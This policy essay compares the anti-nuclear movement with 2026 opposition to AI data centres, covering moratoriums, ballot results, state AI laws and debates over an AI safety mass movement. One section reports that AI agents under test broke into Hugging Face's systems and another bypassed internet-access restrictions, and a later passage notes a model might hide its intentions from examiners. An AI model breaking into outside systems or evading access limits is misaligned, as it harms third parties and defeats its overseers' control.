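4. They hold electricity demand at its actual level and let the extra nuclear power replace oil first, then coal, then gas.
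5. They multiply the avoided carbon dioxide by 40 deaths per million tonnes, a rate they derive from a federal estimate for a proposed pollution rule.

The patent step is the least believable. The largest reactors ever built produce less than half of 4,000 megawatts. The patent category also has little to do with power stations, since it covers things like batteries that run on decaying isotopes. Reactors have their own category, and patents in that category show no link to reactor size in the same statistics. Without this step, the estimate falls to 1.23 million deaths.

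The estimate of extra reactors is doubtful too. Poberejsky and Gex leave Belgium, Spain and Sweden out of the comparison because those countries also cut back, so the United States is compared with countries that mostly kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union. The match before 1979 is also poor. The synthetic country has 49 reactors in 1970, when the United States had 78, but almost catches up by 1980. It was therefore already growing faster before the accident, and some of the later gap would probably have opened anyway.

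The dates are an even bigger problem, because American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex answer that most cancellations came after it, including most cancellations of plants already under construction. That is a fair reason to blame the accident for the loss of some half-built plants, but it can't justify the figure of 188 additional reactors.

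The death rate may also be too high. Poberejsky and Gex also quote a European estimate that implies about 24.5 deaths per million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal. At that rate, the 1.23 million deaths would fall to about 750,000. But American coal plants in the 1980s were dirtier than later ones, so the true rate for those years could have been higher. The health damage from coal is well established, but the number of reactors is the weak part of the estimate.

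### If the closed circle had stayed closed

Without public conflict, the AEC would probably have licensed plants faster, with narrower environmental reviews. It would have tightened the cooling standards eventually, but likely by less and with little outside review. Weak demand would still have limited construction, but utilities might have finished some of the plants they abandoned in the early 1980s, and Shoreham would almost certainly have operated. That suggests a few dozen more reactors at most, each of which could have saved lives by replacing coal.

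Those reactors would also have run under weaker oversight, and accidents can lead to very blunt restrictions. Japan's independent commission on Fukushima called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The sea wall was 5.7 metres high, and the backup generators stood in basements that flooded. In 2016, the government estimated the cost of dealing with the accident at 21.5 trillion yen. Closed oversight had helped cause the accident, which led to a halt at every reactor in the country.

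The two Japanese estimates add up to about 27,500 deaths from the shutdown. At 1,200 deaths a year, blocking the eight American reactors in the table above would take about 23 years to cause as many. On this rough comparison, if outside scrutiny prevented even one accident with a similar aftermath in the United States, it could have prevented as many deaths as blocking those eight plants caused, but not as many as blocking a hundred would cause.

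France, where opponents had little say, is the main evidence on the other side. It has had no accident on the scale of Fukushima, and its reactors replaced a lot of fossil fuel. A closed system can work well when the people running it are competent and careful, but outsiders have few ways to tell in advance whether they are.

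## What has public conflict over AI produced so far?

Most of the public fight over AI in the United States has been about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They are the nearest parallel to reactor sites, because both need land, water and heavy electrical equipment in somebody's neighbourhood, and both need official permission before the owner can earn anything. But a reactor's neighbours lived beside the danger they feared, while the severe risks of frontier AI don't depend on where the computers are. Most people who oppose a data centre worry about something else, usually water or electricity.

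### Seventy-five projects in three months

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. Over the same three months, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, according to Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026). The pace then slowed. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's second-quarter figures and puts the number of groups at 843, hardly more than in March.

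These totals overstate what opponents stopped because they include projects that were only delayed. Many projects also had other problems. In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt site and blamed changes to the zoning rules, but residents had also been petitioning against it. Rogelberg adds that an ageing grid and the cost of meeting regulations held up construction. Utilities' reasons for cancelling reactors were similarly hard to separate.

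Data centre opponents often win much earlier than reactor opponents did. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes how the city council in New Brunswick, New Jersey, dropped a small data centre from a redevelopment plan less than two weeks after the project became public, as more than 300 people crowded into a room built for 80. A company that loses this early has not started building and can look for another town, whereas the owner of Shoreham lost a finished reactor.

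Many local governments have stopped waiting for a proposal. Jefferson Public Radio puts the number of cities, towns and counties with bans or moratoriums at more than 300. In July Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) gave a lower figure, at least 100, for local pauses. The local halts vary a great deal, as these cases from Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, show:

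- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month halt after developers approached neighbouring towns.
- Superior, Wisconsin, chose one year after Google proposed a $2 billion site across the state line in Minnesota.
- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, chose 18 months, to write land-use and environmental rules.
- Independence County, Arkansas, stopped data centres until the end of 2031 because its water supply is limited, although no company had proposed one.

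A six-month halt is crude, but it does little harm and expires automatically. The Arkansas halt is harder to defend. If water is the problem, the county could limit water use and still allow data centres that need hardly any.

### What the larger halts cover

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves alone | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62, July 2026 | Discretionary state environmental permits for sites that can use 50 megawatts or more | Local permits, and sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | When the state finishes an environmental study |
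| Texas, August and September 2026 | New grid connections, then state environmental permits | Most mid-sized projects, according to critics | Permits resumed in November 2026 |
| Maine, vetoed in 2026 | Permits for data centres | Made no exception for one locally popular project | November 2027, if it had become law |
| Seattle, 2026 | New data centres | Existing ones | After one year |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill in Congress | Sites above 20 megawatts with high-performance racks or liquid cooling, and facilities that develop or run AI at scale | Smaller sites for ordinary computing | When Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation |

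New York's data center moratorium became narrower as it moved through the state government. *The Political Backlash to Data Centers* (Rinehart, 2026) describes an early bill that would have barred permits for at least three years, with no deadline for lifting the ban. In June 2026 the legislature passed a milder bill, with a one-year halt for sites above 20 megawatts. The votes were 44 to 16 and 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). After talks with legislators, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order with a threshold of 50 megawatts (Phillips Lytle, *Permitting Paused for Data Centers 50 Megawatts and Above*, 2026).

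The order is better targeted than either bill, but its end date is less clear than the one in the bill legislators passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline for the environmental study, although Brookings describes the pause as lasting up to a year. The pause can also cover applications filed before 14 July that were still pending. A separate review of grid connections does have deadlines, including 12 February 2027 for a white paper.

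Maine's governor vetoed the state's bill because it would have stopped a particular project with strong local support. The governor therefore rejected a popular restriction for being too blunt, which people who see nuclear power as a warning would not expect.

Texas shifted quickly from promoting AI development to restricting data centres. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called the state the epicentre of AI development. By the following August he had ordered its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre seeking a connection, and had paused new connections in the meantime. In September he told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits until the audit was complete. The agency's automated system kept approving some permits, so the agency shut it down and asked for paper applications, as HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*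 (2026) reports.

Abbott lost his re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter halt. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and permits resumed after a halt of less than eight weeks. One of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The halt was easy to undo, but the state lifted it before ERCOT had published the findings that were supposed to justify the decision. ERCOT was due to present them on 10 December.

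Hinojosa can probably restore the pause on her own authority when she takes office in January. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) explains that ending tax breaks and giving towns a say will require the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate. She has said she doubts she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

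The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is the only measure in the table that ties data centres directly to AI safety. It targets AI computing more precisely than the others, but like California's 1976 law on nuclear waste, it bars construction until someone other than the builder meets a condition. Brookings reported in July that the bill had gained little support in Congress. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium. Their outlet supports the cause, and 47 members would be less than a tenth of Congress.

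### The November votes

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided about 40 local measures on data centres and approved nearly all of them. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts restrictive results in 40 of 41, KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 of 45, and Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites 46 of 47 for the whole year. The single exception in each count was one of the mildest measures. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, voters in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a rule that would only have required public hearings before the approval of large industrial projects.

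Ohio had about half the measures. In Sunbury, more than 78 percent voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts, which blocks a $2 billion Amazon project. Granville, Urbana and Hubbard banned all data centres, with 82 percent in favour in Granville. Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* also reports that residents of Upper Sandusky got a 25-megawatt limit onto the ballot with 229 valid signatures, when the city required 212.

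According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), one Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. The measure does better than a total ban on the first test of bluntness because it targets the sites that use the most water. It does badly on the third because officials can't change it even if cooling technology improves.

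The 2026 measures were often more finely tailored than referendums on nuclear power, which usually offered a plain yes or no. National Law Review notes that many apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, such as 180 days, and that state law often protects projects already approved. But the thresholds are partly guesswork. Critics say that megawatts are hard to measure and that the common cut-offs rest on old data about typical site sizes.

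These results look very different from those of 1976, when voters in seven states rejected limits on reactors after the industry spent heavily. Companies spent heavily this time too. One campaign group claims they outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

The scale of the votes probably explains much of the difference. A town can reject a data centre and still use AI, whereas the 1976 measures would have affected a whole state's electricity. The places that voted in 2026 were also unusual, because more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions. Slade and colleagues count only 265,967 votes on all the local moratoriums, 77 percent of them for restrictions. Ohio campaigners had hoped for a statewide measure, but it did not qualify for the ballot, so nobody yet knows how a whole state would vote.

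*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the same elections, and that political committees that favour rapid AI development got few victories for their money. Of the 34 candidates who won governorships, 32 support tighter rules on data centres and 12 support bans or moratoriums, according to KSL.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were on the favourable side. This doesn't show that they lost because of AI, since Republicans in general scored as favourable on data centres and were losing across the country that night. Testing that would require a comparison with Republicans who kept their seats. In September, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's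 position on data centres consistently decides elections.

Newsweek's other finding matters more for AI safety advocates. Data centres had become a partisan issue in Congress, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were still close on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security.

### What do opponents object to?

| Poll | Opposed to a data centre nearby |
|---|---|
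| Gallup, published May 2026 | 71% |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | 75% |
| Ohio Northern University, October 2026 (Ohio only) | 55% |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 76% |
| Milltown Partners, 2026 | 34% (38% in favour) |

Milltown Partners' poll is the outlier. The firm advises AI companies, so some suspicion is reasonable, but it polled nearly 7,000 people and also published a result unfavourable to its clients. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* reports that 49 percent of the same sample supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16 percent opposed one.

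The 28 percent who neither supported nor opposed a site near their home explain only part of the gap, because opposition would reach 62 percent even if all of them were opposed. Differences in wording or in the sample must explain the rest. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a separate Pew survey in which about six in ten people were uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, so discomfort among a majority is the safer conclusion.

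Matthew Yglesias, a political writer, argues that data centres just meet the same resistance as solar farms and blocks of flats. The Milltown figures count against this as a full explanation, because at least 15 percent of the sample supported a moratorium but did not oppose a data centre near their own home, the reverse of wanting it built somewhere else.

Opponents in Gallup's poll most often objected to the use of natural resources. In Coweta County, Georgia, opposition surged after the power company moved to take land from about 300 properties for a transmission line to a data centre. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought pollution from gas turbines at a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI, and Mother Jones traces much of the national movement to those groups. Rogelberg reports that Republican opponents tend to mention secrecy, property values and changes to a place's character.

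Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as rising energy prices. He campaigns on AI, which gives him a reason to see them that way. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor, but voters ranked the economy, high prices and corruption higher. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that after the election some commentators, including the *Washington Post*, thought people wanted "better terms" rather than no data centres at all.

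### The same anger also produced narrower rules

If voters mainly want better terms, legislators can offer them without stopping data centres from being built. In July the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52 to 0 to approve the Ratepayer Protection Act. The bill, sponsored by a Republican from Colorado and a Democrat from Florida, would make regulators charge large data centres for the grid upgrades they need, so that other customers don't pay for them.

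The rule does well on all three tests. A data centre that needs no upgrade would owe nothing, the charge matches the cost, and Congress could amend the rule without reopening the question of whether anyone may build data centres. It also responds directly to mass pressure, and no one has pointed to an expert commission behind it. Public anger can evidently produce a well-targeted rule when the complaint is specific, as the dispute over emergency cooling did in the 1970s.

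Rinehart objects to moratoriums mainly because they do nothing about the grid and water problems that prompted them. He calls them "blunt instruments", and the description fits some of the bills he reviewed in February. A Virginia bill had a threshold of one megawatt and a Georgia bill had none, so both would have covered university research centres and regional telephone companies, although they were supposedly meant for the largest AI sites, which draw 100 megawatts or more.

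Seattle's experience suggests that a moratorium can give a government time to write a better rule, which is Brookings's condition for one to be worthwhile. After four companies approached the city's utility about five large sites, the council stopped new data centres for a year. During the halt, it approved higher electricity rates for them, to start when the halt ends. In Texas, a bill that state senator Charles Perry filed on 12 November would also set rules for data centres, covering cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks, from September 2027. Fifteen other senators had signed it as joint authors, which together with Perry made a majority of the state Senate.

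### Laws about the models themselves

Laws aimed at frontier AI came about differently. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiations brought it close to a law California had passed that autumn. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, which address an obvious weakness in a system that otherwise relies on companies' reports about themselves.

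California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such a bargain between specialists and companies seems unlikely to draw crowds of demonstrators in its favor.

By the three tests, these measures are much better aimed than a ban on buildings. They apply to the developers most likely to create severe risks, they mostly require paperwork and inspection, and legislators can amend them. They may still be too weak, because a safety plan can be accurate and inexpensive to write without preventing the developer from releasing a dangerous model.

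The Senate's vote in July 2025 fits neither pattern neatly. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from regulating AI for ten years. State officials of both parties and child safety groups had lobbied against the provision. They were a much wider group than the usual AI policy specialists, but this was not a mass protest. The provision was itself a blunt restriction, because it would have held back useful and foolish state laws alike. Its defeat left states free to regulate AI, and New York then did so.

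Mass pressure has therefore shaped the rules on data centres, while bargaining among officials, experts and companies has shaped most of the rules on models. A company might still accept an audit because it fears angry voters. But the data centre backlash grew mainly in 2026, after New York had signed the RAISE Act, so it can't have influenced that law much.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a focusing event?

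In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach had the usual features of a focusing event. It was sudden and easy to describe, and it harmed someone outside OpenAI.

Companies responded first. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September, after another agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused a wider range of work on its most capable models. It also shelved a release planned for October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

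Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, as Axios (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies. That investigation, which people sometimes count as a response to the breach, began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, another Axios article from that month.

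On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported the signing under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

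None of this was blunt. OpenAI's pauses mostly affected its most capable models and were made at the company's own expense. They were also completely reversible, since OpenAI alone decided when to resume. By contrast, after Three Mile Island the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no full-power operating licences for well over a year. The accord is more like the inspection body that utilities founded in 1979, but that body worked partly because the NRC could close a plant, and no federal agency backs the accord in that way.

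The breach also seems to have had little effect on the mass movement. The autumn campaigns were about electricity bills, water and the cost of living. One likely reason is that nobody had to leave home, whereas more than 100,000 people fled the area around Three Mile Island. Another is that the 1979 accident confirmed what a national movement had been saying about reactors for years. The movement against data centres had been talking about power lines and wells, so a break-in at a software company gave it no new argument.

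### Do limits on data centres make AI safer?

A ban in Sunbury doesn't affect what Amazon's computers do in another town. Local limits could reduce the risks of frontier AI only by making computing scarce enough nationwide to slow the training of new models. There is little sign of that so far. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest technology companies were expected to invest $745 billion in 2026. Projects worth about $198 billion were blocked or delayed in the first half of the year, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, since a project's cost is spread over several years and a delayed project may still open.

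Even a large national shortfall would buy less time than one might think. Suppose that computing capacity would otherwise grow by a constant factor G each year, and that limits keep it a fraction f below that path. Developers then reach any given level of capacity late by:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln(G)

| Capacity lost | Delay if capacity grows 50% a year | Delay if capacity doubles every year |
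|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 7 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 21 months | 12 months |

These growth rates are illustrative. The formula also treats all computing alike, but a company short of capacity would presumably protect the training of its best models and cut less valuable work. The true delay at the frontier would then be shorter than the delay in the table. A few months could still matter if someone used them well, for example to finish a safety test or pass a law.

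Higher costs are more likely than a national shortage. National Law Review reports early signs that data center sites with permits and power are becoming more valuable, because new limits protect them from competition and let their owners charge higher rents. The largest AI companies already own many such sites and can afford to rent others. Smaller developers have fewer choices, so the backlash against Big Tech may leave the biggest companies in a stronger position.

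Some construction will also move. Morgan Stanley, cited by KSL, expects the country to divide into areas open to data centres and areas closed to them. The pressure can cross state lines, as when a proposal in one state led Superior, a city in another, to adopt a moratorium. We can't tell from a count of blocked projects how many of their owners built elsewhere, but Brookings thinks local pauses will not slow the national build-out.

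A limit that pushes a data centre off the grid may protect its neighbours from higher electricity bills but worsen their air. Tom's Hardware reports that both AI's power needs and concern about the grid have led companies to generate electricity on site, often by burning gas. One Amazon gas plant has permission to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Air pollution also worsened when coal plants supplied the electricity that reactors would have made, but nobody has yet measured the health effects of the data centre limits.

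## Should AI safety advocates expect the nuclear outcome?

AI safety advocates have more reason to expect the nuclear outcome for data centres than for AI models. Opponents could do reactor owners so much harm because a reactor stood in one place, took about a decade to build, and earned nothing until a regulator let it run. A data centre has some of the same weaknesses, but a trained model is software that its owner can run from another state or country and will probably replace within a year or so.

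### How do the two technologies compare?

| Feature | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Effect on the chance of a long, broad halt to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites and large capital | The owner spends most of the money before the plant earns anything, and can't move it | True of a data centre, but not of a trained model | Higher for buildings, lower for models |
| Substitutes | Utilities could burn coal, oil or gas | The public can keep using existing models, but a developer has no substitute for a better one | Higher, while a halt seems to cost the public little |
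| Speed | Rules changed several times while a company built one plant | New models appear faster than legislatures act | Lower, though rules go out of date sooner |
| Rivalry between states | Strong in the 1950s, weaker later | Many politicians see a race with China | Lower |
| Copying and moving | Every plant needs its own site, fuel and licence | Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run a model | Lower, and a halt removes less of the risk |
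| Visible harm | An evacuation in 1979, contamination in 1986 | Mostly complaints about bills, water and jobs | Lower, until a serious accident |
| Industry's political strength | Utilities had money but needed state commissions to approve their rates | Developers have more money and matter more to the whole economy | Lower in national politics, unclear in towns |

Most of these features make a halt to frontier AI less likely than the halt in reactor construction was. Two of them also make a halt less useful, because a limit in one place does little to stop people from copying software or companies from moving their work elsewhere.

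However, the speed of AI development can also help opponents. A reactor that opened five years late cost its owner a lot of interest, but it could still sell electricity for decades. A frontier model that waits a year for permission may be almost worthless by then, because competitors have released better ones. American states mostly ask frontier developers for safety plans and incident reports, so opponents have no licensing case to join. If a government required a licence, with open-ended hearings, opponents would probably have more power over a model than they ever had over a reactor.

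Rivalry between countries makes national politicians reluctant to restrict AI. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues that powerful countries set safety standards, so a country that gives up its lead also gives up its influence over how others use AI. That is reasonable, but a lead makes AI safer only if the leading country uses it to set rules. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also didn't stop opponents of nuclear reactors from winning in court by 1971.

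Few people have yet seen frontier AI do serious damage, but unease about the technology already adds to opposition to data centres. NEPM's *Behind the data center backlash, anxiety about AI* (2026) describes how residents of Holyoke, Massachusetts, stopped a small data centre that, on paper, would hardly have affected power prices or the local environment. In a September poll by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, about 13 percent named distrust of AI and the people behind it as their concern, more than named utility bills but fewer than named the environment or disruption to their community.

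The AI industry's election spending is weak evidence that its opponents are gaining momentum. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that called for a national moratorium on data centres in October 2025, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the industry's election spending was among the best evidence of his campaign's momentum. But companies also spend heavily when they are winning, as the nuclear industry did in the state votes of 1976.

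### Is this the anti-nuclear movement again?

Several commentators in 2026 think so. Alex Pfeiffer, who worked in the Trump White House, compares today's protesters to the Clamshell Alliance in the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026). He argues that the alliance failed to stop Seabrook but the anti-nuclear movement won anyway, because suppliers, engineers and skilled workers dispersed once orders dwindled. When Georgia tried to build reactors again, the work ran years late. China operates 61 reactors and is building 39 more. Pfeiffer expects formal moratoriums to make today's delays to data centres permanent in the same way.

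The nuclear industry did lose skills, but nobody imposed the pause Pfeiffer describes. Utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly because demand for electricity had slowed. Pfeiffer puts the peak of more than 40 orders in 1974, when federal figures show 28, and then skips to 1978, omitting the sudden collapse in 1975. The skills behind data centres are also less easily lost. During a halt, electricians and builders could work on factories and hospitals, and chip makers could sell to customers abroad. A halt of a year or two would lose far less expertise than decades without reactor orders did.

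James Meigs, a columnist for the *Wall Street Journal*, prefers the German comparison. In *Don't Snuff Out the Data-Center Boom*, he argues that Germany's Greens won by combining specific complaints with a vague dislike of technology and capitalism, and that experts could answer only the complaints with facts. He sees the same mixture in anger about data centres, and the Holyoke dispute suggests he is partly right. He also cites a Federal Reserve figure that AI-related investment made up 39 percent of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That gives a national government a much stronger reason to protect the industry than it ever had to protect reactors.

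Meigs concedes that critics of AI have better arguments than the Greens had, but he thinks society can manage the risks much as the nuclear industry solved its safety problems. But utilities began to police themselves only under pressure from the public and the regulator, so someone who wants AI companies to repeat that success should want some of the same pressure.

The slogan that regulation killed nuclear power simplifies the history too much to serve as a forecast. For AI to repeat that history, governments would have to keep changing the rules while a developer was training a model, until the finished model cost more than the human work it replaced. Developers would give up, their engineers would move to other fields, and removing the rules would not bring them back. Hardly anyone who applies the slogan to AI expects this. They usually mean that frightened governments pass rules that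 do more harm than good. That is plausible, but nuclear power is only a partial example of it.

### Would a mass movement ask for the right things?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement. People join movements for a broad idea and a few specific demands, and they may see it as a betrayal when leaders drop one. But useful AI policy changes every year or two. Leicht says that a movement built around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would already have an unworkable central demand, as would one built around a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a count of the calculations that go into training a model.

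Leicht adds that a safety movement would have no way to tell whether it was succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of human extinction. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their purpose. He expects a safety movement to drift towards causes that people feel more directly, such as jobs, the environment and resentment of large technology companies. A politician could then satisfy the movement with a law that does nothing about severe risks.

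The history of nuclear power gives Leicht some support, because Ralph Nader's campaign soon went far beyond what the scientists who recruited him had wanted. Events in 2026 also support Leicht, because politicians have taken up limits on data centres, which voters can see, rather than a halt to AI itself. Most of the leading Democrats whom Axios asked about Sanders's call for a halt avoided the question, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez's office pointed to her work on the data centre bill and declined to comment on halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna backed a pause on building data centres in three states.

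Specialists can also fixate on a number, though. The European Union's AI Act uses the same 10^25 threshold to identify models that may pose the widest risks, and officials and experts wrote it without a mass movement behind them. However, the European Commission can revise the figure without having to persuade such a movement.

Advocates of a movement answer that the public fight will happen with or without them. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape what it does. Extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so a campaign about extinction alone would probably stay small. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants advocates to start with what people already worry about, such as their children or a data centre behind the school, and build from there.

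They can also say that quiet work with officials has produced fragile results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* gives two examples: President Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. A constituency that would punish politicians for such reversals might have made them harder to carry out. But Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at Social Change Lab, points out that the goal of slowing global warming holds climate groups together, though they disagree about nearly everything else. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who fear extinction have no such common goal.

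McCoy's argument is strong for data centres, because that conflict is already under way and legislators are already writing the rules. It is weaker for frontier models, because the most relevant state laws came out of negotiations that few voters noticed. Leicht's own advice is a middle course. He favours narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on both AI and laws against child sexual abuse material. Such a group has less to lose from changing its demands, and its mistakes don't discredit every safety researcher.

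Leicht is especially worried about credibility. He credits the Senate's 99 to 1 vote for state AI laws partly to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors pay to create a movement, opponents can dismiss all public concern as astroturf, a campaign that only looks spontaneous. Data centre protesters already face this accusation. According to Jefferson Public Radio, a developer in Utah claimed that opponents had arrived on hired buses. The accusation doesn't seem to have lost them many votes, perhaps because their neighbours knew who they were. A movement created by safety donors would be more vulnerable to it.

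Confrontational activists also pose a separate risk to moderate ones. Rogers credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with helping more moderate groups win changes on home insulation, although the public disliked the blockades. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly separate, which he doubts they would in AI safety. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt and forbids its members to break the law. PauseAI condemned the attack at once. The violence at Malville harmed the French anti-nuclear movement, so AI safety advocates have good reason to take this risk seriously.

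### Could a temporary pause last for decades?

Matthew Barnett's concern is a halt that nobody manages to end. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will hold back advanced AI for at least ten years longer than an unregulated market would, with no fixed end date. He describes three ways this could happen:

- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
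- They could keep extending a temporary halt, as he thinks Germany did with nuclear power after Fukushima.
- They could pile up requirements until development became impractical, which is how he describes American nuclear regulation.

Some pauses do end quickly, and Barnett gives the example of the scientists who stopped certain genetic experiments in 1974. Against this he sets the 1958 pause in nuclear testing, which he says a treaty made permanent for tests above ground in 1963. (The Soviet Union had in fact broken that pause in 1961, so it is a poor example of a halt that simply continued.)

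He expects a pause on AI to continue by default because nobody can prove that a model is safe. A model might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Governments might also hesitate to end the pause because researchers would keep gaining ideas and chips during it, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability.

This argument is strong against a pause that ends only with proof of safety, because such a pause could become as hard to lift as California's 1976 law on nuclear waste. But Sweden's utilities met a similar condition, Switzerland's moratorium expired on schedule, and Texas lifted its halt on data centre permits within weeks. These cases suggest that a pause lasts when nobody has a practical way to end it. A fixed end date or a test that developers can pass would answer much of Barnett's concern, though a model could pass a test and still be dangerous.

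Barnett also doubts that governments could enforce a long halt without a worldwide police state. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, so a ban that made chips ten times more expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Better methods also reduce the amount of computing needed. In image recognition, one estimate found that the amount needed for a given result halved every nine months. If both trends continued, together they would offset a tenfold price rise in about two years. Eventually someone could train a dangerous model cheaply and copy it onto ordinary machines.

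*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from the research group AI Impacts, replies that societies often stop one field and otherwise carry on as before. Its main example is nuclear power. An American in 1978 who learned that there would be no new reactors for 45 years might have expected war or economic collapse, but other industries kept growing. The article adds that inventive industries cluster in a few cities and don't simply move abroad when regulation suppresses them. Frontier AI also depends on a handful of suppliers and on large amounts of computing that governments can track. Algorithms would improve more slowly during a halt, because money and talented people would leave.

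AI Impacts and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. According to AI Impacts, Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years, and most of AI Impacts' own evidence comes from pauses of about that length. They mainly disagree about much longer halts, for which there is hardly any evidence.

Nuclear power is a weaker example than AI Impacts suggests, however. Regulation was only one reason American construction stopped, so the case can't show that rules alone will halt a profitable field. France, South Korea and China also kept building reactors. AI Impacts answers that existing technology spreads easily but new inventions do not, and that countries still build reactor types from before 1970. That distinction fits frontier AI fairly well, since the severe risks come mostly from the newest systems. But AI Impacts' claim that the outcome was tolerable leaves out the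 people killed by smoke from coal plants that ran in place of the unbuilt reactors.

### Where else has protest restrained a technology?

Protest has worked against other technologies, with very different results. About half a dozen American states banned fracking, which cracks underground rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas. The industry thrived elsewhere, and WXXI News' *From fracking to data centers* (2026) reports that American gas production should reach a record in 2026. The environmentalist Bill McKibben says New Yorkers organised in time because they could see brown tap water across the border in Pennsylvania. In most other places, the wells existed before people understood what was happening.

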